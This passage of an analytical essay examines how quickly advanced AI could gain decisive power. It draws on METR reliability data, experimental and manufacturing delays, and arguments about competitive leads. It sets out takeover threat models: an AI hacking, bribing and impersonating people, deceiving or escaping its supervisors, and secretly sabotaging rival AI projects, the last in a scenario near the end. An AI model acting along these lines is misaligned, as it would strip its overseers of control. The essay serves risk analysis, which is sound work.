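The two sides also disagree about which outcome needs many things to go right. Sceptics describe a takeover as a series of steps, any of which could fail. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes several advantages, such as speed, mathematical ability or the ease of adding hardware, that could each take AI rapidly past human scientists. AI would stay near human level only if none of these advantages were enough.

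If there are five independent routes to an outcome, each with a 30 per cent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 83 per cent. The disagreement is about whether the routes are independent and whether each would be enough by itself. Speed alone, for instance, would not help an AI that was waiting for an experiment to finish.

The essay also argues that people will fail to make AI safe because software is unreliable. It says that complex programs go wrong in dozens of unexpected ways and that secure software lags far behind ordinary software. Sceptics conclude from the same unreliability that AI will fail to take over. Both could be right, since an AI might be too flawed either to follow its makers' intentions or to defeat them. Its failures could then do great damage without ending in a takeover.

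### Human defences can fail too

A power grid, a hospital system and a government are also complex systems that can fail in many ways. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim suggests that technological progress may make civilisation steadily more fragile, because each new system depends on others. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the whole system fails is

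1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*_N)

If a system has 100 components that each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. This is the same calculation as for the 100-step plan, but here it counts against the defenders.

Manheim illustrates the change with farming. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and the family could often borrow from a neighbour if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers. Many farms rely on the same systems, so they can all fail together.

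Society keeps working despite its many ways to fail because people have built in backups and can improvise when these fail. Computer networks are robust for the same reason, though Manheim warns that designers prepare for the faults they expect. An intelligent attacker would look for the ones they didn't expect. Manheim also thinks people make up for some of the fragility of technical systems, but that automation may weaken this protection by leaving fewer people involved.

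Society's fragility makes it easier to damage than to conquer. Destroying a power grid doesn't give an AI control of a country, and the AI needs electricity too. To take control, it has to disable the defences that threaten it while preserving or replacing everything it depends on.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's time-horizon data offer a partial test of the idea that long tasks are chains of steps in which any mistake causes failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple version of this idea fitted METR's early results reasonably well. This version assumes that the AI has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50 per cent time horizon is its half-life. An AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks would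 complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks.

This model also predicts how much shorter the tasks must be if the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements on its original set of tasks. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *tdko's Shortform* relays those for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports those for Claude Opus 4.5.

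| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three models were less reliable on short tasks than the constant rate predicts. Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon but almost the same 80 per cent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had already found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent ones. This seems to support the sceptics, because AI's ability to sometimes complete long tasks was growing faster than its ability to reliably complete shorter ones.

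The measurements for a single model are too noisy to prove this. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, a constant failure rate would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27. A commenter there points out that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. Success can't really rise with difficulty, so chance or the choice of tasks must have affected the result.

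### Failure rates that fall during a task

A later analysis covering many models found a consistent departure from the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. In terms of the 50 per cent horizon *T*₅₀, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5^((*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and rises over time if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer an AI has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

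In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this analysis had probably refuted his hypothesis of a constant failure rate. *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The value for AI had changed little over the years, and nearly all the progress came from lower failure rates at every stage of a task.

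A lower *k* makes AI worse at short tasks and better at very long ones than the constant rate implies. The table shows success rates for systems with the same 50 per cent horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 times the 50% horizon | Practically zero | 0.002% | 2% |

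The second row extrapolates far beyond the data, but the first already weakens the simple chain argument. A 6 per cent success rate is useless to a company that needs dependable work, but it is much less reassuring when many copies could attempt a project that needs to succeed only once.

A falling failure rate might mean that AI recovers from mistakes or understands a task better after working on it for a while. But it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord explained in his original paper. Suppose an AI never fails at half of all tasks and fails at the rest within minutes. Averaged over all tasks, its failure rate would start high and then drop to zero, even though it had never recovered from a mistake. The gap between AI and people may partly have a similar cause, since the human data combine people of different abilities.

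*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that dividing a long project among several AI agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because every new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. With *k* at 0.6, one agent would complete a task twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon 35 per cent of the time, while two agents doing half each would both succeed only 25 per cent of the time. But good checks between the parts can remove the single agent's advantage. If every failure can be detected and each agent can retry twice, the divided project succeeds 77 per cent of the time and the undivided one 73 per cent.

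Newer evidence also suggests that success rates fall less steeply with task length than a constant failure rate implies. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeed without help provide a simple test, because one group of tasks is about twice as long as the other. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Predicted on 4–8 hour tasks | Estimated on 4–8 hour tasks |
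|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

These estimates correspond to a *k* of about 0.45, which is between the values for AI and for people in METR's data. A mixture of easy and hard work could again explain the pattern, but METR's tests can't show whether it does because the newest models can already do most of the tasks.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what would make a takeover difficult. Ord notes that the tasks can all be scored by a computer, involve no interaction with other agents, and put few limits on resources. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that AI did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. A plan that has to stay hidden from intelligent opponents is an extreme case of a messy task, so even a 99 per cent score on METR's tests would not show that an AI could carry out such a plan.

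### How long unreliability would last

We can still use the data to estimate roughly how long AI would spend in the stage where it sometimes completes a given kind of project but often fails. If the failure rate is constant, the 50 per cent horizon has to double about nine times for success on a task of fixed length to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. With *k* at 0.6, it has to double about 15 times. If each doubling takes four months, close to the recent pace, this stage lasts three to five years.

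The upper end of that range is especially uncertain. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the Weibull gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. The data can't show which is right about very high reliability, because both curves fit the middle of the range well.

Several years of frequent, visible failure would give people many chances to learn, as sceptics expect, but that estimate assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. If automated research cut each doubling to a month, this stage would last nine to 15 months, and an AI would be failing at its most ambitious projects only shortly before it could complete them reliably.

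## From knowledge to physical power: experiments, factories and time

The evidence on long tasks comes almost entirely from work on computers, where an AI can see the result of an action within seconds or minutes. To gain power over the physical world, an AI also needs facts that nobody has recorded, which only experiments can supply. It then has to build, buy or take control of the things its plans require. Faster thinking shortens some of this work, but it doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting or cells dividing.

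### How much an experiment can teach

People who expect a fast takeoff accept that experiments take time. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a shopping trip on horseback. A car would shorten the journey but not the time spent in the shop, so Amdahl's law applies here too.

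The website argues that more intelligent systems would still greatly shorten the wait, because they would learn more from each experiment and run more experiments at once. It also estimates in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that machine superintelligences on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times as fast as people, and concludes that physical tests "probably would not be much hindrance".

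Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* mentions a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from a result. Each bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. He thinks this limit is far above what people achieve. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely designs works, and each round of testing answers one yes-or-no question and has to finish before the next can begin. Under this limit, at least 20 rounds are needed to guarantee finding the working design.

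| What each round achieves | Rounds needed | Time at one week a round | Time at three months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a tenth of the remaining designs | About 130 | 2.5 years | 33 years |
| Rules out half | 20 | 5 months | 5 years |
| Rules out all but one in a thousand | 2 | 2 weeks | 6 months |

A better experimenter moves down the table by choosing more informative tests. Running many tests in parallel has the same effect but requires more equipment. Neither changes how long each round takes, which varies enormously between fields. A program may run in a second, while a crop needs a season and some side effects of a drug may take years to appear. The claim that experiments would hardly slow a superintelligence is therefore plausible for some technologies and doubtful for others.

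### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky's best-known example assumes that a superintelligence would need almost no trials. It designs microscopic machines by calculation, gets unwitting people to make the first ones, and uses those to build far more capable machines. The superintelligence soon has overwhelming power and no longer depends on human industry. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

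*Contra EY*, a reply posted within days, objects that new kinds of engineering have always needed trial and error. Two very fast projects relied on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. The Wright brothers, who had little to build on, took four years to produce a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship. The essay concludes that an AI would need human labour for at least 30 years, however intelligent it was.

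A commenter points out that these intervals include years when few people were working on the problem or suitable materials didn't exist, whereas an AI could work continuously and would start with everything people have already published. Another commenter accepts the need for trial and error but expects an AI with human cooperation to get through it much faster than people do. These replies seriously weaken the 30-year estimate, because the time inventions took under human conditions doesn't establish how long their experiments had to take. They give much less support to the idea of success on the first try.

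The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the research behind Yudkowsky's example in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration began work on machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. It planned to complete three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational. This long series of calculations didn't lead to a working device. However, the group had less money than it wanted, so its missed schedule doesn't show that the machines are impossible.

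An AI could try to do the missing experiments in secret, but *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it would need very specific data about the machines it wanted to build, which unrelated experiments wouldn't provide. This objection is much weaker if companies want the technology and pay for the research. The AI would then have laboratories and willing staff, though the companies would also see many of the results.

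Readers of titotal's post disagreed about how much it matters if this route fails. Some thought that people who have cited one mechanism for years should become at least slightly less confident when it looks infeasible. Others replied that nanotechnology was only an illustration of the real argument, that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

Both points have some merit. In the earlier example of five independent routes, ruling out one route lowers the chance that at least one is open from 83 to only 76 per cent. But if nanotechnology fails because it needs long physical experiments, the same problem may affect other routes that depend on new inventions, and the chance should fall by more.

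### Can calculation replace experiments?

An AI that could simulate the physical world accurately would need few experiments. The laws that govern ordinary matter are well known, but using them exactly is usually impractical because the amount of calculation grows so quickly with the size of the system.

Suppose a computer represents space as a grid with ten points in each of three directions. One electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so describing its state takes 1,000 numbers. Electrons affect one another, so describing two together takes a million numbers, and describing ten takes 10³⁰. A computer with a thousand times as much memory can therefore handle only one more electron. Physicists use approximations instead. With a common kind, the work grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle ten times as many. High-quality simulations can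 still take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and the approximations contain errors.

Some sceptics make a more general argument from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The writer Gwern sets it out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to refute it. In shortened form, it runs:

- Premise: most problems that matter to an intelligent agent become intractable as they get larger.
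- Premise: even a far better agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
- Premise: solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and these have small consequences.
- Conclusion: superhuman AI would not change the world very much.

Gwern rejects every premise. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while practical work needs good answers in ordinary cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

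People can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow markings on the floor. Similarly, a commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI designing proteins to avoid ones whose behaviour is hard to predict. An engineer only needs to understand enough materials to build something that works.

This answer defeats the claim that complexity keeps AI close to human ability, but it is less effective against the trial-and-error objection. A computer can calculate the length of a route and prove, without an experiment, that no route is much shorter. With a new material, researchers may need a measurement to find out how wrong the approximation was. Good simulations can reduce a thousand candidates to ten, which saves a great deal of laboratory work, but someone still has to make and test those ten.

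Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, compared with a human record of 2,882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8 per cent of the time. Advantages can also accumulate, as they do for an investor who earns slightly more each year and reinvests the gains.

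The comparison with chess is incomplete because chess players start with the same pieces. An AI that begins with no factories, land or workers has to use its skill to make up for what it lacks. How quickly it could do so depends on the contest. An advantage in trading can produce money within days, but better machine designs produce nothing until somebody builds the machines.

### Three loops with different delays

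Building things is slow even when the design is finished. *Contra EY* includes comments by an engineer or programmer writing as anonymousaisafety, who explains why an AI couldn't simply take over a factory through the internet. No factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even highly automated ones make a specific set of products, need physical changes to make anything else, and rely on workers to bring in materials or assemble the parts. Even with all the specialised machinery in place, a complex chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product.

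These delays affect AI progress too, once it depends on new hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. Their figures, which they call very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
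|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

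Some steps are much quicker than the table suggests. Companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and a factory can start making a new chip design within weeks. Doubling the number of AI chips in existence takes longer, about a year at the recent rate of growth.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build about twice as much, provided they don't run short of raw materials. If their designs also improve, output more than doubles. Software research isn't guaranteed to scale this way, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

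AI will probably automate software first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the necessary data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices, while chip production involves a huge range of physical jobs. Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion involves only the software feedback loop, an AI-technology explosion adds the chip-technology loop, and a full-stack explosion also adds the chip-production loop. They estimate about a 75 per cent chance of acceleration with the software and chip-technology loops, and 90 per cent with all three.

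They consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, AI progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only after robots start expanding industry. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then slows until new hardware arrives. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips. They think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom calls "fast", is very unlikely because computing power is limited and training models takes time.

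### A six-month loop and a three-year factory

Software could get far ahead of industry. Suppose a company starts building a chip plant, which would normally take three years, on the day its software loop begins. The loop runs for six months and makes AI software a thousand times as efficient. By then the plant is one-sixth complete, with 30 months of work left at the normal pace. The first chips come four months after it opens.

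| Effect of the new AI on the remaining construction | Plant opens | First chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 40 |
| All of it goes twice as fast | Month 21 | Month 25 |
| Half of it goes five times as fast, the rest doesn't change | Month 24 | Month 28 |
| All of it goes five times as fast | Month 12 | Month 16 |

Even in the last row, the software loop ends ten months before the new plant delivers its first chip. All the gains in the first six months therefore have to come from existing hardware. They can still be large, since a thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings, while a plant large enough to double the world's supply of AI chips would add only one.

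At the end of month six, the company would have extremely capable AI in a world with almost the same factories, power stations and machines as before. If overpowering humanity requires new chips from new plants, people would still have about ten months after the software explosion, even if construction went five times as fast. The construction delay would not protect them if existing equipment is enough.

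### Robots and people who follow instructions

An AI can start getting physical work done without robots by directing people. It could tell a technician which part to replace, watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. Trainees could then do some jobs that now require years of experience, which would ease shortages of skilled labour.

The gains from better direction are limited, however. If a construction crew spends half its day waiting for decisions, looking for faults or redoing work, perfect instructions can at most double its output, after which the number of workers is the limit.

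Robots could remove this limit by helping to build more robots. If a fleet of 10,000 doubled every year, it would pass ten million in ten years. If it doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. Davidson and colleagues suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days, and point out that fruit flies, which have brains as well as bodies, can double their population that quickly. They accept that machines may not be able to match this. The example shows that physics allows such growth in living things, but it gives little guidance on how soon an industry that needs motors, metals and chips could grow nearly as fast.

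*Contra EY* argues that an AI that wanted to survive couldn't move against humanity until robots had replaced humans throughout the supply chain. Even a pencil depends on logging, mining, shipping and electricity, which together take millions of people. An AI depends on far more complicated products, and would soon fail without the people who maintain them.

This is a good argument against an early attempt to eliminate humanity, but a weaker one against an early takeover. An AI could have decisive capability while still relying on human labour. Conquerors have usually kept the conquered population at work. The AI's hold on power would be less secure than if it had robots to do the work, though, because people could strike or sabotage equipment.

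### Capability, power and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world around it, which also depends on its access and resources. They expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. On this view, a sudden rise in capability would not bring an equally sudden rise in power, and people could decide how much control to hand over.

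The distinction is sound, and even people who worry about takeover rely on it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* accepts that an AGI alone in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one sent to seventeenth-century London would also be severely constrained. It argues that modern society offers far more opportunities. Anonymous customers can rent computing power, and people conduct many relationships through text, voice and video, all of which an AI can fake.

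The essay deliberately leaves out advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and superhuman manipulation. It considers an AI that thinks about 100 times as fast as a person, has an excellent memory and plans better than people do. Such an AI could begin online by hacking, bribing people and impersonating them, and later direct human workers or build robots. The author concludes that this would be dangerous even without any new scientific discoveries.

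The main reply to the argument from slow adoption is that an AI seeking power needs access to enough money, computers and people to carry out its plan, and it might get them by deception. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system because many people have to agree that it is safe and useful, but a power-seeking AI doesn't need the approval of most hospitals, banks or ministries. Competition could also lead some companies to give AI broad authority long before the average company does.

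But an AI that avoids the normal process by acting secretly can't openly order a factory, recruit thousands of workers or run a large series of experiments, so it may have to settle for slower methods or smaller plans. An AI that works openly can use all these resources, but it depends on permission that people can withdraw. The pace of ordinary adoption is therefore a poor guide to how soon an AI could obtain money and access, but a better guide to how soon it could control a large part of industry with the owners' consent.

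## How a lead over rivals could become decisive

A company or state with superhuman AI can't do as it pleases if its rivals have AI that is nearly as good. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it has to get so far ahead that its rivals can't stop it even by acting together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if progress speeds up, a lead of a few months could make the leader's AI that much more capable, even if the lead in time never grows.

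### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

Bostrom compares two rival projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, one behind the other. When the front cyclist reaches the top and speeds up downhill, the distance between them grows, although the time between them stays the same. In his example, AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI is doing most of the work of improving itself.

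The ECI gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, a four-month lead is worth 5 points. If the leader alone then goes ten times as fast for four months, it gains 50 points, more than the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The rival gains 5 points in that time, so the gap grows from 5 points to 50. For a rival that follows the same path later,

gap in capability = lead in time × leader's pace of progress

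Nobody knows how many points would be decisive, because the index measures benchmark performance, not power over rivals. The tenfold speed-up is also only an assumption. At twice the old pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a four-month lead would equal 10 points.

The gap also depends on what the rival does in the meantime. In the table, the leader starts 5 points ahead and advances ten times as fast for four months.

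| The rival | Gap after four months | Time the rival then needs to gain that many points |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 50 points | 40 months |
| Speeds up as much as the leader, but four months later | 50 points | 4 months |
| Speeds up as much as the leader at the same moment | 5 points | 12 days |
| Gets nine-tenths of the leader's gains from public research | 10 points | 27 days |
| Obtains a copy of each new model a month late | 12.5 points | 1 month |

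A rival that speeds up four months later stays 50 points behind while both keep up the faster pace. Once the leader's progress levels off, the rival catches up within four months. The leader therefore has to use its advantage before then, either to gain lasting power or to stop the rival.

Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The gap between the two countries ranged from one month, for putting a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Two projects would therefore be unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted only days or weeks, but several probably would if it lasted decades. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

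A long lead isn't always decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb for 49 months before the Soviet Union did, but didn't take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, readers disagreed about whether the United States could have done so. One thought that a country without moral constraints might have bombed Soviet cities and kept its monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

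### Would a lead last?

The research organisation RAND contrasts two views of a lead in AGI. In the first, rivals catch up by investing and imitating, as they have with other technologies, and the only uncertainty is how quickly. In the second, the leader can entrench itself so that rivals never catch up.

Hanson holds a strong version of the first view. He argues that a project can't take over the world unless it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined, and he sees no reason why one project should. Innovators usually sell access to their improvements, which pays for their next projects and lets everyone else build on the results. A project that keeps everything secret gives up this income. Better software also helps people outside the project write better software, so the feedback speeds up the leader's competitors too. He compares expecting a lone project to invent superintelligence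 to expecting, in the year 1000, that a single blacksmith could create all of modern industry.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that a leader can pull further ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it can use its own secret discoveries as well as everything the world publishes. If the world publishes 900 discoveries a year, the leader keeps 100 of its own secret, and the runner-up keeps 60, then the leader can use 1,000 new discoveries and the runner-up 960. The leader's advantage grows even though it does only a small part of the world's research.

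Hanson was also thinking of a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. In the discussion that Grace ran, Christiano pointed out that a team with a $1 billion budget would produce only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. A project that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold rise to produce the same share, so the objection weakens as AI projects grow. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception, and thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's.

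A project is much more likely to keep its work secret through a short takeoff than a long one. If serious leaks happen at random about once a year, the chance of avoiding one is 72 per cent over four months but only 2 per cent over four years. Investors might also be much more willing to fund a project without sales for several months than for several years. Hanson's points about leaks and trade are therefore good reasons to expect a slow takeoff to spread power, but weaker reasons to expect the same if the takeoff lasts only months.

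Rivals who learn of a new training method still have to make it work and train a model with it. A rival that steals the file containing a trained model gets the model's abilities at once, though it needs enough chips if it is to run as many copies as the leader. Imitation can become harder as the gap grows, since a rival too far behind may be unable to understand or use the leader's latest methods. Bostrom adds that the leader might sabotage its competitors.

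### Leads in a gradual takeoff

Even if AI spreads gradually through the economy, one project could end up dominant, as Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument was:

- Premise: at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
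- Premise: if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as 30 years was then.
- Premise: technology projects often have leads of this length, and one could keep its lead for a few years because leaks and the need for income would not grow as fast as the pace of research.
- Conclusion: there is at least a 30 per cent chance that some project could take over the world if it chose to.

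As evidence for the historical premise, Kokotajlo says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, though he admits he is no historian. He also argues that leaks don't always close a gap quickly, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

He later found a serious mistake in the premise about keeping a lead, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world has 100 good ideas a year, a three-year lead means 300 secret ideas. When the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000. He now thinks keeping such a lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year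 one would have been during the twentieth century.

This is consistent with Bostrom's cyclist analogy, because the two cases differ in who produces the progress. If each project accelerates through its own secret work, the lead in time stays the same and the gap in capability grows, whereas if most of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the gap grows only a little and the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

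Christiano has agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but not a company. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of its government through lobbying and campaigning with the help of AI, without needing to fight a war against it.

The speed of progress also affects which countries and companies could lead. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to start in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. If progress also requires better chips, chipmakers and their suppliers gain influence, including those in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it requires many more factories, power spreads further, and China and the Gulf states may play a larger part.

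### How far ahead the leaders are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag equals the 5-point gap in the example above.

The leading AI companies have stayed close to one another. On METR's time-horizon tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 three months later. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI overtook Anthropic within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Companies that trade places every few months don't yet have the lasting lead that a decisive advantage would probably require, though an overall score could hide a large lead in one ability.

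These comparisons cover only models that outsiders have been able to test. A company that holds its models back may be much further ahead than it seems. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Suppose two companies appear equal, but the first releases its models six months after finishing them and the second after one month. The first is then five months ahead, which is about 6 points at the usual pace and more than 60 if both progress ten times as fast.

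Such secrecy has happened before in a field that needs little equipment. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academic researchers independently discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

### What happens if the best systems stay internal

Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research AI to themselves. Rivals then couldn't use the leader's best model for their own research or train cheaper models to imitate its answers (distillation). Keeping a model internal would also free chips for research. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that a company would otherwise pay researchers $1 million to do.

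A company can keep its best model secret and still earn income by selling a weaker model distilled from it, as another interviewee expected. Hanson's trade between projects would then continue, but buyers would always get technology from an earlier stage of the leader's progress. If the delay stays at four months while progress becomes ten times as fast, the gap between the product they buy and the best internal model grows from 5 points to 50.

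Government intervention came up in seven of the interviews as a reason a company might fail to keep its best AI to itself. Bostrom expects states to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, and to consider stealing or destroying projects abroad. Nationalisation would transfer a company's lead to its country, and theft or destruction could end it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to respond sensibly. A government that can't see how far ahead a rival is may fail to react to a real danger, or may attack because it fears a lead that doesn't exist. According to Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. They also warn that a decisive lead could weaken checks and balances inside a country, for example between branches of government.

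### Power without a sudden lead

AI could also gain decisive power without any project getting far ahead of its rivals. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how companies could hand over more and more work to AI because it is cheaper and faster and makes fewer mistakes. As AI takes over the routine jobs, the remaining work requires more flexibility, which gives companies a reason to build more general AI and to give it more responsibility. Large parts of society could end up under AI control without a sudden jump in capability or a feedback loop in AI research. A slow takeoff therefore isn't necessarily safe, although this route doesn't support the claim that takeoff will be fast.

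An AI could cause a disaster without controlling the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI might reach this level through a few abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, while remaining worse than people at other things.

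A close race between AI systems makes early attacks more likely. An AI might have a 10 per cent chance of taking over now and a 60 per cent chance if it could wait a year unchallenged. But if a rival is 90 per cent likely to act first and defeat it, waiting leaves it with only a 6 per cent chance, so attacking now gives it better odds. Near-equality between AI systems can therefore lead to great damage even if it prevents any of them from gaining a decisive advantage.

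### The company's lead and the AI's

A leading company's managers and its AI may have different aims. Managers who wanted to use the lead to seize power would need their AI to obey them and enough employees and officials to go along with the plan or fail to notice it. They might also decide against it. Kokotajlo thinks people who had built trustworthy AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

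An AI acting for itself doesn't need the managers' agreement, but it starts without legal control of the chips it runs on. Even if it is ahead of other companies' AI, its own supervisors can still restrict its access or shut it down. It could escape or deceive them, or gain control while officially remaining an adviser. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI's advice to a large company has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting it. The AI steers the company towards greater power and writes code that secretly sabotages other AI projects.

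Bostrom suggests that an AI could also keep secrets better than a human organisation. Companies lose secrets because employees resign, talk to competitors or disagree with their managers. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so there might be no insiders for a rival to recruit.

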